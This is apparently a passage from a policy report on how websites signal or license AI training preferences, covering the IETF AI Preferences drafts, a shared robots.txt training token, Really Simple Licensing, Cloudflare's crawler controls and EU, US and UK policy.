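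IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) also record that one participant wanted the standard to state that a site's terms of use legally prevail over its signals. Others replied that terms a site posts on its own are different from a negotiated contract, and that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal documents. The draft is neutral, so a signal neither strengthens nor weakens whatever contract claim a forum has under terms that forbid training.

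Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, set out the current version. Suppose that the plumber's forum publishes this string:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

The forum has refused training and allowed search, and its preference on AI answers is "unknown". A search engine could still train a ranking model on the plumber's answer, because the search category overrides the others if the model is used only for search. Anyone could also train a spam filter on the answer, because a spam filter doesn't generate content. If two signals about the same page conflict, the more restrictive one applies, but a contract that permits the use will probably override both.

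One disputed passage would require developers who distribute a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training data. This requirement resembles the pass-on duty in responsible AI licenses. Like share-alike terms, it would burden open models most.

The draft carries a notice that it does not reflect consensus, and Keller and Thomson write that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences." IETF records listed an August 2026 deadline for both documents, which passed without a standard. The IETF's archive of the group's mailing list showed no new last call by November 6, when the chair was asking members about a meeting in February 2027.

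### One name for four developers

Four companies did not wait for the group. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would honor a shared opt-out from AI training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification and submitted it to the IETF the same day. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces its example:

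```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name in the top line stands for a purpose rather than a crawler, so a site can refuse training by every participating company without listing their bots. The ordinary rules for matching addresses apply, and this site has refused training on everything except its press kit. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* adds no new kinds of line to robots.txt. This is practical because Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognize, as Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*.

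An asterisk rule never counts as a training preference under this scheme. A site that has used one to block all bots for years has therefore not opted out of training under the scheme, although crawlers that obey robots.txt will still stay away. An "allow" line counts as a preference in favor of training, not just as the absence of an objection. An American developer could cite it as evidence of an implied license, so owners should write one only if they want to permit training.

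None of the four companies honored the signal when they announced it. Microsoft set a start date of February 1, 2027, and Google is aiming for early 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises to implement it "in the coming months" and calls the effort voluntary. Kelley wrote that Anthropic had already started implementing it. The companies also interpret the signal differently. Google will treat it like a rule against Google-Extended, so it will also keep a site's pages out of Gemini answers that draw on the web. On March 1, 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs, so site owners who rely on them will have to switch.

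Cooper (2026), who directs a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, stresses in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that Kelley's proposal has no official standing. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and people submit more than a thousand a year. But she thinks the proposal could become the standard in practice if enough sites adopt it. She also notes that the signal has no search preference, although Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, could have given sites a simple way to allow search while refusing training. By her account, the industry's attention has moved from training to using web pages in AI answers.

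The signal may become more than voluntary in Europe. All four companies signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to respect machine-readable protocols that rightsholders widely use. If millions of sites add Kelley's lines, the companies would have trouble arguing that the commitment doesn't cover the signal. But the signal is attached to a web address, so a developer who gets the plumber's answer through Common Crawl would have to look up the forum's preference separately. OpenAI has not yet published details of how it will apply the signal.

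### Really Simple Licensing

A group of publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL) in September 2025. It lets an owner refuse or name a price, while Kelley's signal only lets an owner refuse. One of RSL's founders is Eckart Walther, who helped create the RSS format for news feeds. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium, Quora and Ziff Davis backed it from the start, and version 1.0 of the specification came out that December.

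Under RSL, a site owner adds a line to robots.txt that begins with "License:" and gives the address of a second file. That file lists parts of the site, the uses the owner permits or forbids, and what the owner wants in return. The owner can ask for credit, a subscription, a fee for each page crawled, a fee each time an AI answer uses a page, or a contribution to the commons like the one CC signals would have requested. A crawler that accepts the terms can get a digital token from a license server and present it with each request. RSL also has a nonprofit collective that is meant to negotiate for its members, much as ASCAP does for American songwriters.

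The forum could use RSL to offer search for free and charge for training. But the file is only an offer, and a developer that takes the threads without paying has not clearly accepted it, so the forum has the same problem of notice as with its terms of use. If training on the threads is fair use, the developer doesn't need a license. Google's software would also ignore the "License:" line.

No developer of a leading AI model appears to have committed to RSL. Its backers at launch were mostly companies that sell content or serve websites. Members of the AI Preferences group describe RSL's category for AI answers as compatible with their own, so a developer could support both.

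There are also competing signals. A consent registry that began as RSL Media, with the actor Cate Blanchett among its public supporters, lets people declare whether AI may use their work, voice or identity. It has since changed its name to the Human Consent Foundation because, according to its *Protect Human Creativity*, it is "not a licensing organization" and wanted a name that didn't suggest one.

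### Cloudflare as a gatekeeper

Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare, so it can block crawlers, whereas a text file relies on them to comply. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system for paid crawling.

Cloudflare's system uses a status code, 402, that the web's designers reserved for payments decades ago and hardly anyone used. The site owner sets one price per page for the whole site, and can let some crawlers in free and block others. A crawler that requests a page gets a refusal with the price attached. It can repeat the request with a line agreeing to pay, and Cloudflare then delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and pays the owner. The crawler has to sign its requests with a cryptographic key so that nobody else can run up its bill.

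This solves the problem of consent that weakens website terms, because a developer that agrees to a price has plainly made a deal. But if the forum charged one cent a page for 40,000 threads, a full crawl would earn it only $400. A developer that paid the same price for five billion pages would owe $50 million and have good reason to be selective.

In September 2025, Cloudflare added preference signals, which let its customers use a "Content-Signal" line in robots.txt to allow or refuse search, AI input (use in AI answers) and AI training. Cloudflare put the line in the files of more than 3.8 million domains whose robots.txt it manages, allowing search, refusing training and stating no preference on AI input. In accompanying text, it declares that any refusal is an express reservation under the EU's text and data mining rules. That claim is open to doubt, because the directive calls for a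 reservation by the rightsholder, and many of the domain owners may never have looked at the file. A court might still accept that they adopted the reservation by leaving it there.

In September 2026 Cloudflare tightened its defaults for new customers again. They now block the fetchers that load pages for AI assistants, as well as training crawlers, on pages that carry advertisements. Treating pages with and without advertisements differently makes commercial sense, because an advertiser pays nothing when an assistant reads the page in a person's place, while a company that publishes a product manual may want assistants to read it.

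Cloudflare can block a developer that crawls under its own name and refuses a site's terms. A developer that disguises its crawler might get in, but in the United States it then risks a circumvention claim like Reddit's against SerpApi. It would not face that claim for ignoring robots.txt alone.

Cloudflare has much less power over a company that also runs a search engine. Google uses the same crawler to collect pages for its search results and for the AI summaries above them, so a site that blocks Googlebot loses the readers it gets from Google search. EDRLab, a European nonprofit that works on digital publishing, reports that dominant search engines claim they will drop a page from the index if its owner allows search but refuses AI input. A vocabulary for opt-out signals cannot by itself protect websites from losing search traffic when they refuse.

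### The European Commission's list

EU law already gives opt-outs force, but it doesn't name the valid formats. In May 2025 the EU's Intellectual Property Office reported that no single opt-out method had become the standard. From December 2025 into January 2026, the European Commission consulted on which protocols it should recognize under the AI Act and the code of practice. It planned to publish a list of generally accepted protocols and review it regularly.

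The list appears not to have come out by early December 2026. Until it does, companies that signed the code must follow robots.txt but have to judge for themselves which other signals rightsholders "widely use". A publisher that relies on the tag from the PYMNTS page, Cloudflare's line or an RSL file can't be sure that a developer will look for it. The main benefit of the list would be that developers could no longer claim not to know about the signals on it. But fixing the list too early could leave a small publisher that had picked an unlisted format worse off than before.

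The Commission also ordered a feasibility study of a central opt-out registry. Owners would record each work once, with an identifier or a digital fingerprint, and developers would check their datasets against the registry before training. A photographer's opt-out would then also cover copies on other sites, such as a fan's blog, which the photographer's own robots.txt file cannot do.

A private opt-out registry has existed since 2022, when the startup Spawning let artists search a training dataset and mark their pictures. Stability AI agreed to leave marked works out of a later version of Stable Diffusion, and by March 2023 there were 80 million of them. Most came from agreements with the platforms ArtStation and Shutterstock, not from individual artists. An official registry would probably depend on platforms too. It would also have to check that people own the works they register, and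 to recognize text that someone has trimmed or edited. People are unlikely to register informal writing such as forum posts.

### Licensing deals and the buyers of AI tools

While the standards groups argued, large holders of content signed contracts. OpenAI licensed material from the Associated Press in 2023 and from News Corp, the Financial Times and others in 2024. According to press reports, the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, Google's deal with Reddit about $60 million a year, and Amazon's deal with The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The sellers have large archives, a steady supply of new material or the means to sue, and most have all three, so individual bloggers rarely get offers.

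Such deals could become a norm through fair use law, because courts consider whether a use harms the market for a work. If developers routinely pay for training data, a publisher can argue that a developer who uses its work without paying is destroying a real market. *AI Licensing* (2025), a running list kept by the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, presents the deals as evidence of "robust and expanding licensing markets". So far the argument has had little success on training. In 2025 the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both refused to count lost training fees as market harm, because any copying would look harmful if the fee an owner might have charged for it counted as a loss.

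Most of the contracts are also confidential, so their terms don't spread the way a published standard does. And they weaken collective refusal. Many of the sites that removed their restrictions on GPTBot did so after their publishers signed with OpenAI, which suggests that at least some owners had used the opt-out to bargain. On this evidence, the deals have set a price for large holders' data and left everyone else with signals that developers may honor without paying.

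Collective licenses are the most promising way to extend payment to smaller rightsholders. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reported on November 12 that Yahoo had become the first company to take a license from the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search. Spotify pays rightsholders from a common pool according to how often people play their songs, and the same method suits AI search because the software can record which pages it used. Training doesn't produce such a record, so Yahoo's license is more likely to start a norm for AI answers than for training. Yahoo is also only one licensee, and it doesn't develop a leading model.

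Customers who buy AI tools have done less than they could to make developers respect limits on data use. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that a former Stability AI executive founded in 2024, certifies models whose developers had permission for their training data. Adobe has sold its image generator partly on the claim that it is safe for commercial use. But Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all promised in 2023 to cover many business customers' costs if a copyright owner sues them over a model's output. A company with that promise in its contract has little reason to ask how the developer treats robots.txt. A large government or publisher could still make compliance with a named standard a condition of purchase, but the standard would have to be finished first.

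### Refusal, incumbents and the open web

Critics object to preference signals for opposite reasons, and many publishers think the signals are too weak. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers still depend on each company to honor the new signal. Meta, xAI and ByteDance did not join the announcement, and the companies that did can change their policies, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's page fetcher.

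A public promise has some legal weight. Reddit's unfair competition claim against Anthropic relies on the company's statements that it obeys robots.txt, and the Federal Trade Commission has punished companies for breaking promises about data. A developer that announces support for a signal and then secretly ignores it therefore takes more risk than one that never promised anything, which gives developers a reason to avoid making such commitments.

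Another worry is that the companies writing the rules will benefit from them. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have been active in the AI Preferences group. The four companies behind Kelley's signal trained their early models on a web with few restrictions, and a newcomer would now face more. The four can also afford licenses for material that the signal puts off limits. *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, from the internet governance newsletter digitalmedusa, adds that the limits of small and open-source developers get little attention in the debate.

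This objection is stronger against licensing deals than against the signal. Only a rich company can pay News Corp, while a company of any size can have its crawler read one more entry in a file it already downloads. Newcomers lose the data either way, but with the signal they lose it because the owner refused.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thinks the signals could become too strong. In June 2026 it criticized the AI Preferences group and another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, which is developing ways for bots to prove their identity cryptographically. The EFF grants that AI bots can overload websites and that publishers' fears about money are understandable. But it argues that preference signals could become legally binding in some countries, and that sites could use bot authentication to admit only an approved list of bots, shutting out competitors, critics and anyone who can't pay.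 Journalists, security researchers and the Internet Archive rely on automated access to public pages.

The group has answered part of the concern about signals. The current draft leaves existing copyright exceptions alone, and in Europe the exception for scientific research applies whatever rights the owner has reserved. Under the narrower definition of training, scholars who train Word2Vec on old books would not violate an opt-out, because the model generates nothing. Translation and text-to-speech count as part of search. But participants at the April meeting disagreed about libraries' concerns. One wanted the document to list reasons for disregarding a signal, such as research or accessibility, so that cautious institutions would not give up lawful work. Others replied that the IETF should not make policy, and the September draft contains no such list.

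The EFF's case is stronger on authentication. Supporters of authentication can fairly reply that sites already block bots, often by guesswork, and that a signature would let an archive show it isn't a disguised scraper. But Cloudflare's defaults show how quickly a gatekeeper's choice can reach millions of sites. If most of those sites admitted only signed bots with a commercial arrangement, a graduate student running a crawler would have to ask for permission thousands of times. Exceptions for archives and researchers would reduce the damage, but somebody has to write them into the defaults because few site owners will add them on their own.

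### What Congress and Parliament had done

American lawmakers have left most of this to private parties. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. Senators have proposed bills that would let copyright owners subpoena training records, or sue developers that use their works without consent, but Congress had passed neither by late 2026. In March 2026 the White House told Congress that it considered training on copyrighted works lawful but that the courts should settle the question. It also suggested that lawmakers help rightsholders negotiate collectively without breaking antitrust law. That could help collectives like RSL's, because competing publishers who fix a common price risk an antitrust suit.

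In the United States, private rules arrived first, and no federal statute backs them. A site that adopts Kelley's lines in 2027 will have the companies' promises, a possible argument about implied license, and contract and copyright claims of uncertain strength.

In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception for data mining, including commercial AI training, that owners could opt out of, much as in the EU. About 11,500 people and organizations responded, and only 3% of those who answered through the online survey supported that option. Musicians and authors campaigned against it, and the House of Lords repeatedly tried to add transparency duties for developers to a data bill. The bill passed without them as the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but it required the government to report on copyright and AI. In that report, published in March 2026, the government said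 it no longer had a preferred option. Britain still has no exception for commercial training, and it has no opt-out system because, in principle, owners don't need one without such an exception.

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, moved faster than the country's lawmakers and ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI features in search. It could impose this rule because it had designated Google as a firm with special market power in search. In June 2026 Google introduced a switch that covers whole domains, and it must offer control over individual pages by March 3, 2027, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes the change as a response to feedback from publishers and discussions with regulators. The AI Preferences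 group had been trying since 2025 to define the same separation between search and AI answers, but its draft still had no agreed wording.
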